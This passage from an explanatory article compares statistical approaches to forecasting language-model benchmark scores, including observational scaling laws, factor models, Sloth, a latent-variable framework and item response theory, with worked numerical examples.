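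The 1.5-point error may be partly luck, because there were so few test models. When the top fifth of models on AgentBench were held out instead, the error rose to about 8 points, and the law underestimated the strongest models. HumanEval had the largest weight on both benchmarks, which suggests that coding skill matters for agents. GSM8K's weight was large on AgentBoard but slightly negative on AgentBench, so more detailed interpretations of the weights are less certain.

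The GSM8K laws also predict how much a prompting technique will help as models improve. For a Llama 2 model trained with 10^23 FLOP, the fitted curves give 7% for direct answers and 19% with chain of thought. At 10^24 FLOP they give 18% and 64%, so the gain grows from 12 points to 46. Self-consistency adds only about 1 point at 10^23 FLOP and 5 at 10^24.

These figures are easy to state because Ruan and colleagues convert abilities back into compute. They take the fitted logit for a model and ask how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to reach the same value. For GSM8K with chain of thought, the preregistered formula is

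logit = 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 WinoGrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77,

with every score between 0 and 1. Within the Llama 2 family, the logit is also about 2.04 log₁₀(C/10^21) − 5.53. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, has scores that give a logit of −2.32. Setting the two expressions equal gives C ≈ 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth of the 3.9 × 10^23 that BLOOM really used. Microsoft's small Phi-2 has a logit of 0.81, equivalent to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or more than 50 times its recorded compute. Ruan and colleagues point out that other models generated much of Phi's training text, and that the record leaves out the compute this took.

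Equivalent compute thus measures a model's ability in familiar units and does not estimate how much compute anyone spent. Its value depends on the target task as well as on the model.

### No room for measurement error

Some of the weights in these formulas are strange. If other scores are held equal, a higher score on the multilingual XWinograd benchmark lowers the forecast for mathematics. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, XWinograd has the largest weight, 34.27, and 10 extra points on it would raise a forecast from 15% to 84%. The benchmarks are strongly correlated, so no single weight means much by itself. But it seems unlikely that subtraction depends so heavily on what XWinograd measures. More plausibly, the formula reflects a peculiarity of the benchmark or of the weaker models.

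Kearns traces this kind of problem to PCA itself. Let B be the table of scores, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model. PCA writes it as

B = WT,

where W contains the weights and T the values of the components. For the whole table, the factor model x = Lf + e becomes

B = LF + E.

Kearns reads PCA as this model with the errors E set to zero. PCA also requires the columns of W to be at right angles, which a factor model does not. In the factor model, the effect of leaked test questions or an awkward answer format can be assigned to E, while in PCA it has to be included in ability. In the four-model example, a leak that added 10 points to the last model's mathematics score would raise that model's first component by 8, with the weights unchanged.

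Errors can also distort the weights. Suppose three benchmarks measure one ability equally strongly, and the ability has a variance of 1. Two benchmarks are precise, with error variances of 0.2, and the third is noisy, with an error variance of 2. PCA on unscaled scores favours the benchmarks that vary most, so it gives the noisy benchmark nearly twice the weight of each precise one. A factor model with correctly estimated error variances gives it a tenth of the weight of each precise one. Standardising the scores before the PCA would help, but the noisy benchmark would still get about half the weight of a precise one.

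Setting E to zero slightly simplifies what Ruan and colleagues did. They kept three of eight components, which left about 3% of the variance unexplained, and that 3% no doubt includes some error. But PCA minimizes the unexplained variance, so a large error in one benchmark tends to end up in one of the components kept. For example, the "programming" component consists mostly of HumanEval, and the analysis can't separate programming skill from whatever is peculiar to HumanEval. A factor model would need a second programming benchmark to separate them.

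Ruan and colleagues had defended their choice in advance. They argue that using fixed weights to calculate a model's abilities directly from its scores, instead of estimating unobserved quantities for every family, makes the analysis much more robust and lets them include closed models such as GPT-4. The robustness argument has some merit. PCA always has a solution, whereas the factor model that Ilić and Gignac had planned failed with impossible negative variances, and 47 models are not many for estimating loadings and error variances together.

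The argument about closed models favours scores over compute, but it doesn't favour PCA over factor analysis, because a fitted factor model's ability estimates are also weighted sums of benchmark scores and work just as well when a model's compute is secret. Accurate forecasts are a better defence of PCA, since components full of benchmark quirks should predict new tasks badly, and these mostly predicted them well. Components with less error could still have predicted better, and in Kearns's direct comparison latent factors forecast unseen tasks more accurately. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the idea that model families differ in efficiency but treats abilities as latent, so that idea can be separated from the use of PCA.

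## The view that scale belongs inside the measurement model

PISA's statisticians let family background predict a student's ability, and ability predict the student's answers. Some researchers give scale the same place in a model of benchmark scores. In its simplest form, this takes two equations for each language model:

f = w log n + u

x = Lf + e.

The first equation is a latent regression of the abilities f on log n, where n is the number of parameters (training tokens or compute could take its place), w is the effect of log n on each ability, and u is the part of each ability that scale doesn't predict. The second is the ordinary factor model, with scores x, loadings L and errors e.

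Suppose there is one ability, measured from the average model, and it rises by 0.5 with every tenfold increase in parameters. A model ten times the average size should have an ability of 0.5. If its scores together imply an ability of 0.9, u is 0.4, so the model is more able than its size predicts. On a mathematics benchmark with a loading of 0.8, it should score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it scores 1.0, the other 0.28 is error. A curve that predicts scores directly from scale can't separate the extra 0.4 of ability from the 0.28 of error. A factor model without scale can separate ability from error, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.9 came from size.

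Both simpler models are special cases of this one. If u is zero for every language model, ability depends only on scale. If w is zero, scale has no effect and the psychologists' model remains. The analyst estimates w and the spread of u from the data, so they don't have to choose between the two beforehand. The main drawback is that every language model needs a recorded size, which rules out many proprietary ones.

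### The structured capabilities model

In an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns built a model of this kind for BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), whose tasks include identifying which of two sentences is sarcastic and naming the shape that a piece of code draws. Kearns used Open LLM Leaderboard results for 4,395 models, after excluding 181 with missing scores. The leaderboard covered 19 of BBH's 23 subtasks, each with 146 to 750 multiple-choice questions.

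Because scores follow an S-curve, Kearns transforms them before fitting a linear model. The starting point is the three-parameter IRT curve. If B is a model's score on a subtask and c is the guessing rate, then

B = c + (1 − c) σ(α(B′ − β)),

where β is the subtask's difficulty, α its discrimination, and B′ the level of ability that the model brings to the subtask. To solve for B′, first subtract c and divide by 1 − c. This gives the score corrected for guessing, (B − c)/(1 − c), which equals σ(α(B′ − β)). The distance from there to a perfect score is (1 − B)/(1 − c). For any t, σ(t) divided by 1 − σ(t) is e^t, so dividing the first quantity by the second gives

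(B − c)/(1 − B) = e^(α(B′ − β)).

Taking logarithms and rearranging,

B′ = β + (1/α) ln[(B − c)/(1 − B)].

For example, a score of 70% on four-option questions gives 0.45/0.30 = 1.5, whose logarithm is 0.41, so B′ is 0.41 when α = 1 and β = 0. Changing α or β only stretches or shifts a subtask's transformed scores, and the loadings and averages of a factor model can be adjusted to compensate.

Kearns then writes the model for all the scores at once as

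B′ = L[w log n] + E.

B′ is now a table of transformed scores, with 19 rows for the subtasks and 4,395 columns for the models. L contains each subtask's loadings on five capabilities. The vector log n lists the natural logarithms of the models' parameter counts, and w contains five weights, one for the effect of log n on each capability. E is a table of errors the same size as B′.

Taken literally, this equation gives all models with the same number of parameters the same capabilities. It would also make five capabilities pointless, because multiplying L by w leaves a single slope on log n for each subtask, just as in a curve based on size alone. Kearns avoids this by giving each model's capabilities a residual, so the full equation is B′ = L[w log n + U] + E, where U corresponds to the u above. By Kearns's count, a factor model with five capabilities already requires estimating 124 numbers,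 and including size adds only five more.

One of the transformation's two weaknesses is that the IRT curve describes a single question, and matches the average over a subtask exactly only if all the questions are equally difficult. Suppose half the questions have a difficulty of −2 and half a difficulty of 2, all with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. A test-taker with an ability of 2 would score 74%, but a single curve for difficulty 0 predicts 88%.

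The transformation also magnifies noise near the guessing rate. On a two-option subtask, going from 75% to 76% raises B′ by 0.08 (again with α = 1), while going from 51% to 52% raises it by 0.71. With 250 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by 3 points. At or below 50%, B′ is undefined. Eight of the 19 subtasks have only two options, so for weak models much of the variation in B′ must be luck.

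### Predicting a withheld subtask

Kearns tested the model by withholding each subtask in turn. After fitting the model to the other 18, Kearns estimated every language model's five capabilities and used linear regression to relate them to the transformed scores on the withheld subtask. Kearns fitted the regression to the language models with the lowest 80% of scores on that subtask, then used it to predict the scores of the top 20%. Kearns did the same with five principal components, as in the observational scaling laws, and with log parameter count alone. The table gives the mean squared errors on the top 20%, in units of B′, not percentage points.

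| Withheld subtask | Structured capabilities | Principal components | Size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 19 | 1.156 | 1.473 | 3.561 |
| Temporal sequences | 5.879 | 10.087 | 25.289 |
| Average of the other 18 | 0.894 | 0.995 | 2.354 |

The structured model's average error is 22% lower than the principal components', but about 70% of this advantage comes from one subtask, Temporal sequences, in which a language model reads an account of somebody's day and works out when that person was free. Without this subtask, the advantage shrinks to 10%. Kearns found that the capability behind it is mostly present in the largest models, so results from the weaker 80% of models probably provide little information about how steeply scores rise among the strongest. Every method did badly on Temporal sequences, and squaring the errors gives such failures a lot of weight.

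The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks. If the two methods were equally good, it would win at least 12 about 18% of the time. Kearns reports that the difference in average error is not statistically significant, with p = 0.637. That value matches a test that treats the two lists of errors as unrelated. A paired test is more suitable because both methods predicted the same subtasks, but its p-value of about 0.18 is still not significant.

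Even a clear win for the structured model would have been hard to interpret, because it differed from the principal components in three ways. Kearns fitted it to transformed scores but calculated the principal components from raw ones, as Ruan and colleagues had done. The structured model also had an error term and information about size. Any of these differences could explain its better predictions, so the experiment only weakly supports the claim that the principal components predicted less well because they didn't account for measurement error.

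Both methods predicted much better than size alone, but like the observational laws, they needed each model's scores on other tasks, in this case the remaining 18 subtasks.

Kearns calls size an "upstream cause" of capabilities but says the statistical model can't establish causation. Kearns also notes that the analysis covered a single benchmark and was exploratory, so it didn't test a theory of what the capabilities should be.

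### Sloth

Kearns's only measure of scale is parameter count. Two models with 7 billion parameters count as equally large even if one was trained on ten times as much text, and the equation has no term for the developer's recipe. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, include both tokens and model family. Their name is a pronunciation of SSLaws, short for "skills scaling laws". For a benchmark with guessing rate g, they write

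score = g + (1 − g) σ(λ · θ + b),

where θ lists the model's latent skills, λ contains the benchmark's loadings and b sets how easy it is. Each skill in turn follows

θ = a_f + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ log N log D,

where N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and f is the model's family. The three slopes differ between skills, but all families share them. Only the intercept a_f belongs to the family.

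The second equation comes from economics, where it describes how a firm's output depends on inputs such as labour and capital, and on how efficiently the firm uses them. Here a_f is the family's efficiency, which covers the quality of its data, its post-training and anything else its members have in common. The last term lets the effect of extra parameters depend on the amount of training text. If β₁ and β₂ were equal and β₃ were zero, the skill would depend on scale only through the product of N and D, and therefore only through compute.

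Ruan and colleagues had given each family its own slope and starting level, and estimating a slope requires models of several sizes. With shared slopes, one small model from a family is enough to predict the scores of its larger models. Consider an example with one skill, a loading of 1, a slope of 0.6 on the natural logarithm of N, and no interaction. A family's 7-billion-parameter model scores 55% on a four-option benchmark, which is 40% after correcting for guessing, or −0.41 on the logit scale. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text would gain 0.6 × 2.30 = 1.38, for a logit of 0.98. This corresponds to a corrected score of 73% and an actual score of about 79%.

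Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 30 model families (53 counting instruction-tuned versions separately) and the twelve benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They withheld all but the smallest model in each test family and predicted the scores of the larger ones. When they tested a base family, they also removed its instruction-tuned counterpart from the training data, and vice versa, because the counterpart's scores could have revealed those of the test family.

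Sloth often had lower errors than laws based on compute or on principal components. The most informative comparison is with a version without latent skills, which gave each benchmark its own slopes and each family a separate intercept for every benchmark. Sloth's errors were similar or lower, although with three skills it estimates only three intercepts per family instead of twelve. This supports the idea that a few skills account for most of what the twelve benchmarks have in common. Results were similar when the two smallest members of a family were available.

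A version of Sloth without family intercepts also did well on some benchmarks, so the intercepts aren't always necessary. In the most flexible version, Maia Polo and colleagues replaced the logistic function with a small neural network for each benchmark, which can learn any rising curve. They warn that this version isn't guaranteed to extrapolate to models very different from those in the data.

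To interpret the skills, they used a model with three skills and the ordinary logistic curve. They called the skills reasoning, which loads on benchmarks such as GSM8K, MATH and BBH; knowledge, which loads on ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande; and instruction following, which loads mainly on IFEval, a test of obeying precise instructions about format. Reasoning depended mostly on parameters and little on tokens, while knowledge rose strongly with both. Instruction tuning greatly improved instruction following, but that skill no longer had a clear meaning when they fitted four skills.

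Sloth can also forecast a model's scores on tasks outside the original twelve and, unlike the observational laws, can do so before the model exists. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted it without Llama 3 70B, estimated that model's skills from its size, number of training tokens and family, and then used a curve fitted to other models to convert those skills into a HumanEval score. The predictions for the base and instruction-tuned versions were reasonably accurate, and reasoning was by far the most important skill for writing code.

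They also predicted the benefit of repeated attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem has a 1 − 0.9^10 = 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. They used estimated skills to predict these chances on every MATH problem for the largest models of three families, and the resulting curves were close to the real ones. But they had only seven models from which to learn how each problem depended on skills, so the curves for individual problems must be very uncertain even if their average is good.

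### Treating families as a sample

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, a later paper by Maia Polo and colleagues, keeps Sloth's equation for skills but treats the family intercepts differently. Sloth estimates a separate intercept for each skill in each family. The newer framework treats the intercepts as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates how the intercepts for different skills correlate across families.

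The change matters because most families are tiny. The team's data has 285 models in 170 families, an average of 1.7 per family, partly because each fine-tuned version counts as its own family. When a family has only one model, its intercept absorbs much of the chance variation in that model's scores. Under the bell curve, an uncertain family's estimate moves towards the average, as a student's does in the PISA calculation.

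The framework also describes how scores scatter around their predicted values. It uses a beta distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1, with variance

μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ),

where μ is the predicted score and φ is the benchmark's precision. If φ is 99, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points at a predicted score of 50% and 3 points at 90%. Scores below the guessing rate cause no difficulty here, because only the prediction has to stay above that rate.

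To fit the model, the team maximises the likelihood of the observed scores without committing to any particular value of the intercepts. For one family, the likelihood is

∫ [product of p(score | a, N, D)] π(a) da,

where the product runs over all the family's models and benchmarks, and π is the bell curve for the intercepts a. The integral is an average over possible intercepts. Suppose, for simplicity, that a could only be −1 or 1, with equal probability, and that the family's scores had a likelihood of 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The family would contribute the average, 0.4. Afterwards, the probability that a is 1 would be 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6), or 75%. The real calculation approximates the average with 10,000 random draws.

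As in any factor model, the analyst could mix the skills in different ways without changing the fit. The team prevented this with four anchor benchmarks, each depending on only one skill: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for instruction following, HellaSwag for common sense, and BBH for logical and linguistic reasoning. Other reasonable anchors gave similar loadings. A model with six skills did slightly better on a standard criterion, but three of the six were highly correlated, so the team chose four.

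The team proves that, under certain conditions, the estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, which lets it calculate standard errors. In simulations, the 95% confidence intervals for the effects of scale contained the true value about 95% of the time. Coverage was worse for the other parameters. With ten benchmarks, coverage for one benchmark's intercept fell from 90% with 100 families to 73% with 150 and 53% with 200. The team suggests computational difficulty as a cause. A small bias in the fitting procedure would produce this pattern, because the intervals narrow with more data but the bias remains.

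The standard errors may also be too small for the real data. The framework assumes that families are independent, but many of the 170 families are fine-tunes of the same few base models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.

### Prediction intervals and slopes

The framework's most useful addition is a range for each forecast. To predict a large model's score, the team draws plausible values for the shared parameters, then a plausible intercept for the model's family given its smaller members' scores, and then a score from the beta distribution. They repeat this many times, and the middle 95% of the simulated scores form the prediction interval. The team tested this on withheld models including Qwen 2 72B, Yi 1.5 34B and Llama 3 70B, and nearly all the intervals contained the real scores.

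Most intervals were fairly narrow, but those for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, were wide. Most of the width came from the scatter of the scores and very little from uncertainty about the estimated parameters, so adding more models of the same kind would not narrow the intervals much. Letting φ depend on parameter count and training tokens narrowed some of them.

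The estimated slopes partly contradict Sloth's. For mathematics, the slope is 0.43 for log parameters and 0.77 for log tokens, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.09. For common sense, it is 0.84 for parameters and 0.38 for tokens. Sloth found that its reasoning skill, which included mathematics, depended mostly on parameters. The two skills differ, because the newer framework separates mathematics from BBH, where parameters have the larger slope. Still, it would be unwise to treat either set of slopes as a fact about mathematics.

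The equation for skills is also poorly suited to deciding how to divide compute between model size and data. At a fixed budget, log N + log D is constant, so when the interaction is weak, the best choice is to put as much as possible into whichever has the larger slope. For a budget of 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, the framework's optimum is 180 million parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, but 17.8 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens for common sense. Both token counts are at limits that the team imposed to keep the answer within the range of its data. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because it has separate terms for size and data, so a lopsided division raises the predicted loss.

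### How the latent models compare with simpler laws

The paper proposing the framework objects that Ruan and colleagues' abilities are uncorrelated by construction, whereas it found correlations above 0.5 between the family intercepts for BBH and those for both MATH and HellaSwag. This is a fair criticism if the abilities are supposed to be real skills. The paper also argues that the observational approach fits and predicts poorly because it has a separate coefficient for each combination of family and benchmark. That describes ordinary compute laws better than the observational law, in which a few abilities connect all the benchmarks, and the paper's comparison of predictions doesn't include the observational law.

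That comparison does include Sloth, which they criticise for lacking statistical guarantees. The table gives the average absolute error over the twelve benchmarks for the withheld models. The ranges cover versions with two to five skills.

| Method | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Compute alone | 14.2 |
| Parameters, tokens and their interaction | 11.0 |
| Compute, with family intercepts | 4.8 |
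| Parameters, tokens and interaction, with family intercepts | 6.1 |
| Sloth, logistic curve | 7.0–8.8 |
| Sloth, learned curve | 5.9–11.7 |
| Latent-variable framework | 7.1–8.8 |

The simplest law with family intercepts, which has no latent skills, had the lowest error. The framework's preferred version, with four skills, had an error of 7.1 points. It predicted MATH much better than the simple law (3.4 points against 8.2) but MMLU much worse (9.5 against 2.6). The team acknowledges that its method performs slightly worse than the simple law, but defends it as easier to interpret.

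Adding family intercepts to the compute law produced by far the largest improvement, from 14.2 points to 4.8. Knowing the family therefore seems to matter more for these forecasts than having a measurement model. The test included only about ten models. According to *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, the training data excluded the test models' families altogether, but that would have left no way to estimate those families' intercepts. Presumably the data included the smaller models from each family, as it did for the prediction intervals.

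### What the models share

All three hybrid models assume that scale affects skills in the same way everywhere, but they differ in what they allow to vary.

| | Structured capabilities | Sloth | Latent-variable framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of scale | Parameters | Parameters, tokens and their interaction | Parameters, tokens and their interaction |
| Shared by all models | Loadings and effects of scale | Loadings and effects of scale | Loadings, effects of scale, and the distribution of family intercepts |
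| Separate for each family | Nothing | A fixed intercept for each skill | A random intercept for each skill |
| Separate for each model | A residual for each capability | Nothing | Nothing |

With 170 families and four skills, Sloth would estimate 680 family intercepts. A compute law with an intercept for each family and benchmark would estimate up to 2,040. The framework fixes the variances at 1, so it describes the same variation among families with six correlations. It can still estimate any family's intercepts afterwards.

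Sloth and the framework have no equivalent of Kearns's residual. If one member of a family is unusually good at everything, perhaps because its training run went especially well, they can only represent its high scores as unrelated chance deviations on different benchmarks. The structured capabilities model can represent a language model as unusually capable for its size, but it can't attribute this to the family, so it can't use one Llama model's success to predict another's. A statistical model could include both a family term and a residual for each language model, although separating them requires families with several members.

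The assumption of shared slopes is harder to relax, because estimating a family's slope requires models of at least two sizes, and the average family in the framework's data has fewer than two models. The framework's paper suggests that future work could give each family its own slopes, as Ruan and colleagues did.

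## The same view fitted to individual test questions

Sloth and the other hybrid models describe a benchmark by its average score, so their loadings and intercepts hold only for one set of questions. If the benchmark's makers removed the ten easiest questions, most scores would fall, and the analyst would have to estimate the intercept again. Fitting the model to answers to individual questions avoids this. Each question gets its own difficulty, separate from the abilities of the language models, so an ability estimated from some questions can predict the answers to others. This also solves a problem with Kearns's transformation, which used one S-curve for questions of different difficulty. The analyst can instead give each question its own curve and average the curves.

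### Ability as a straight line in log compute

Truong and colleagues combine an ordinary IRT model with a scaling law. For a language model trained with C FLOP,

θ = a log C + b

expected score = average over all questions j of σ(d_j(θ − z_j)),

where z_j and d_j are the difficulty and discrimination of question j. These are the same for every language model. The slope a and intercept b belong to one training recipe, so recipes can differ both in how able their models are at a given compute and in how fast they improve. Truong and colleagues chose a straight line because the estimated abilities lay close to one on all ten benchmarks they studied. They estimate the abilities first and fit the line afterwards. The upward slope is therefore a real finding and not a result of the assumptions, although the line ignores the uncertainty in each ability.

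Suppose a recipe has a = 1 and b = −21, with logarithms to base 10. A model trained with 10^21 FLOP then has an ability of 0, and one trained with 10^23 FLOP has an ability of 2. The test has three questions.

| Question | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance at 10^21 FLOP | Chance at 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 12% | 88% |
| Hard | 3 | 1 | 5% | 27% |
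| Average | | | 30% | 70% |

Most of the improvement comes from the medium question, which has the steepest curve and a difficulty between the two abilities. If a second hard question replaces the easy one, the expected scores fall to 7% and 47%, but the abilities are still 0 and 2. A curve fitted to the first test's average scores would therefore not predict scores on the second test.

*Position* (2025) shows that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates, and argues that IRT therefore brings in its own theory of capability. In the example, suppose one model answers the easy and medium questions correctly and another answers the easy and hard ones correctly. Both score 67%, but the most likely ability is 2.0 for the first and 1.0 for the second. The formula gives the medium question twice the weight because of its discrimination, and treats a correct answer to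 the hard question as more likely to be luck. This may be sensible for a large test, but it is a modeling choice that taking a simple average doesn't involve.

### Fewer numbers and fewer questions

A table of answers from M language models to N questions has M × N cells, and every one would have to be measured if the cells were unrelated. The one-parameter IRT model describes the whole table with M abilities and N difficulties. Truong and colleagues used 6,612 checkpoints (versions of models saved during or after training) and 37,682 questions, so their table has 249 million cells and the model would need only 44,294 numbers. However, they estimated a separate ability for each of ten benchmarks, and the two-parameter version also needs a discrimination for each question. This raises the count to about 141,000, still less than a thousandth of the number of cells.

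Once the questions' constants are known, a few well-chosen questions are enough to estimate a new language model's ability. A right-or-wrong answer provides d²p(1 − p) of information about ability, where d is the question's discrimination and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. With a discrimination of 1, this is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only 0.05 when p is 95%. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information, so fifty questions give a standard error of 0.28 if p is 50% on each, and 0.65 if p is 95%.

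Adaptive testing uses this formula to pick each question according to the current estimate of ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tried it on checkpoints from six pretraining runs, after estimating the questions' constants from 102 other models. On MMLU, the adaptive test used a fiftieth as many questions as random selection, but its results predicted ranks on a related benchmark better and fluctuated less between checkpoints. The predictions improved mainly because models were scored by estimated ability instead of percentage correct, and the fluctuations shrank mainly because the questions were chosen adaptively.

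### Answer probabilities and Beta-IRT

Scoring an answer as right or wrong doesn't show how close a language model came to the correct one. Suppose an early checkpoint gives the correct option a probability of 5% and a later one gives it 30%, but both give some other option 40%. Both are scored as wrong, although the later checkpoint is clearly better.

Truong and colleagues therefore use the probability itself, in a method they call Beta-IRT. The curve is still σ(d(θ − z)), but they treat the observed probability as a draw from a beta distribution centred on the curve. They fit the curve by minimising the Beta loss, the negative logarithm of the beta density at the observed probabilities. If the curve's height is p, a right-or-wrong answer has variance p(1 − p), and the beta distribution has that variance divided by 1 + φ, as in the latent-variable framework. With a precision φ of 24, one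 observed probability measures p as precisely as the average of 25 right-or-wrong answers.

This matters because few language models are available to calibrate the questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and the one-parameter model, Beta-IRT recovered the difficulties almost perfectly from two test-takers, while ordinary IRT needed at least 64 for comparable accuracy. But the simulated probabilities differed from the true curve by only about 0.01, so two test-takers were bound to be enough. For example, if a test-taker with a known ability of 0 gives the correct answer a probability of 0.73, the difficulty must be close to −1. Real language models don't follow the curve so closely. Beta-IRT was also more accurate than ordinary IRT with the two-parameter model, but its typical error reached 0.7 in some cases.

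Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found a smaller advantage for probabilities in a simulation where they were noisier. Starting from 100 test-takers with right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 with probabilities made the question constants slightly more precise than adding 100 more with right-or-wrong answers. They also note that some companies don't release their models' answer probabilities, and that a model that reasons before answering has no simple probability for the correct option.

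For 22 models with both right-or-wrong answers and answer probabilities, Takayama and Shimizu found that the right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates. A model that assigns 40% probability to the correct option and 20% to each of the other three scores 1 if its answer is marked right or wrong, but 0.4 if it is scored by the probability of the correct option. When they converted the probabilities into right-or-wrong answers, much of the difference in average scores disappeared. An analyst who calibrates questions with probabilities should therefore be careful about adding a proprietary model that has only right-or-wrong answers.

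### Choosing between pretraining datasets

Truong and colleagues tested their method on a practical decision, choosing the text to train a large model on. They used models that Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) had trained for *DataDecide* on 25 mixtures of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Every model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest used roughly 6 × 10^20 FLOP. All ten benchmarks were multiple-choice.

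In each trial, Truong and colleagues calibrated the questions on five randomly chosen mixtures. For the other 20, they estimated abilities from 50 adaptively chosen questions per benchmark, fitted the line in log compute to the smaller models, and extrapolated to 1 billion parameters. They then measured decision accuracy, the share of the 190 pairs of mixtures that the forecasts put in the right order, and averaged it over five trials. Guessing would give 50%.

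The reported 99.9% reduction compares the 50 questions from one benchmark with the total for all ten. A new checkpoint actually answers 500 of the 37,682 questions, a reduction of 98.7%.

The main competitor was the two-step method, which predicts loss from compute and then score from loss. One version predicted accuracy, and another predicted the average probability of the correct answer. On ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, Beta-IRT did about as well as the probability version, and both beat everything else. Beta-IRT did best on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA, but found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The ties suggest that on good benchmarks most of the benefit comes from using probabilities, with or without IRT. Truong and colleagues accept that calibrating the questions on such benchmarks may not be worth the effort if only the average score matters.

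They attribute the three failures to questions that are too similar in difficulty. The standard deviation of difficulty is only 0.19 in BoolQ, compared with 0.55 in ARC-Challenge. But this similarity can't be the whole explanation, because questions of equal difficulty can be very informative about models near that level. The questions in BoolQ and HellaSwag gave little information about models of any ability, so low discrimination is probably the larger problem.

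The comparison also leaves out a simpler method, which is to rank the mixtures by the scores of models with 150 million parameters, without any extrapolation. Magnusson and colleagues had found that this put about 80% of pairs in the right order, and that none of the eight versions of the two-step method they tried did better for the same compute. Beating the two-step method on some benchmarks is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show that a developer choosing a dataset needs a scaling law.

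### Predicting harder questions from easier ones

If difficulty and ability are separate, an ability measured on easy questions should predict performance on hard ones. Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into an easy and a hard part, estimated every checkpoint's ability from the easy part alone, and predicted how scores on the hard part would rise with compute. They also used abilities from ARC-Easy to predict scores on the harder ARC-Challenge. The predicted curves were mostly close to the real ones. The new models had not answered any of the hard questions, but the calibration models had, so the method can't forecast scores on a benchmark that no model has been tested on.

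Abilities on the two ARC benchmarks correlated at 0.99, and most other pairs of benchmarks also correlated highly, with BoolQ as the main exception. Truong and colleagues therefore suggest that abilities may transfer quite widely. But much of this correlation must come from the range of models in the sample, which runs from barely trained ones with 4 million parameters to fully trained ones with 1 billion. Hofmann and colleagues found that fitting each of their six benchmarks separately worked better than using either a single ability for all six or a model with several abilities.

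A question's constants also depend on the test conditions. Truong and colleagues warn that difficulties calibrated under one setup may not hold under another.

### Repeated attempts

Like Sloth, this approach can predict how much a model gains from using more computation after training to attempt each question several times. For each question, the IRT curve gives p, the chance of success on a single attempt. The chance of at least one success in several attempts can be calculated from p, and the average of these chances over all the questions is the expected score.

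The usual method estimates each p from that question's own results, which works badly for hard questions. If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it has a 61% chance (0.99^50) of failing all of 50 attempts. If it does, the estimate of p is zero, and so is the forecast chance of success for any number of attempts, although the real chance of at least one correct answer in 500 attempts is 99%. IRT can avoid this because it combines the model's results on other questions with other models' results on this one.

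Truong and colleagues used 2,500 attempts by each of 12 models at 120 questions from two years of the AIME mathematics competition and two versions of MMLU. They calibrated the questions on eight models and estimated the abilities of the other four from 50 attempts per question. Across 100 random divisions of the models into these two groups, the IRT forecasts were more accurate than the usual forecasts for nearly every combination of model and benchmark.

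This evidence is preliminary, as they acknowledge, because it comes from four test models at a time. They also removed questions that models almost never solved, reasoning that these don't help to distinguish between models. But such questions matter most when models get many attempts, so the forecasts may be less accurate for a complete benchmark.

### The bifactor model in AI Cartography

Truong and colleagues give a language model a separate ability on each benchmark and don't say what the benchmarks have in common. Hardy and colleagues study this using the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard, which contain about 20,700 questions, and answers from 4,281 models whose size was recorded.

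Their preferred measurement model is a bifactor model, in which every question depends on two abilities:

chance of a correct answer = σ(a₀g + a_k s_k − b).

Here g is the model's general ability, s_k is its specific ability on benchmark k, and b sets how hard the question is. The discriminations a₀ and a_k differ between questions. The specific abilities are uncorrelated with g and with one another, so s_k covers only what the questions in benchmark k share beyond general ability. Ilić and Gignac fitted their bifactor model to total scores, not to single questions.

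Hardy and colleagues drew small random samples of questions from each benchmark because fitting all the questions at once would have taken too much computation. They fitted the model to each sample and combined hundreds of results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This method also shows whether a finding depends on particular questions.

The study compared six structures, including a single general factor and six unrelated benchmark factors. The most flexible one, a bifactor model with correlated specific abilities, best reproduced the correlations between questions but predicted held-out answers badly. Given one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right one a higher chance of being correct 77% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary bifactor model. Six unrelated factors also reached 95%, but did not reproduce the correlations between benchmarks.

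The ordinary bifactor model is therefore a reasonable compromise, although its fit is not especially good. Its RMSEA of 0.05 is acceptable, but its CFI of 0.84 is well below the usual cutoff of 0.95. Hardy and colleagues argue that statisticians derived these cutoffs from much smaller datasets.

### Why measurement error distorts slopes

Hardy and colleagues next let the abilities depend on size. In simplified form, each of the seven abilities follows

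ability = β log₁₀N + (type of model) + (contributor) + u,

where N is the number of parameters. The type of model covers post-training and merging, among other things. The contributor effect covers whatever models from one Hugging Face account have in common, and u is the rest. Each ability has its own β. The program fits this latent regression together with the bifactor model.

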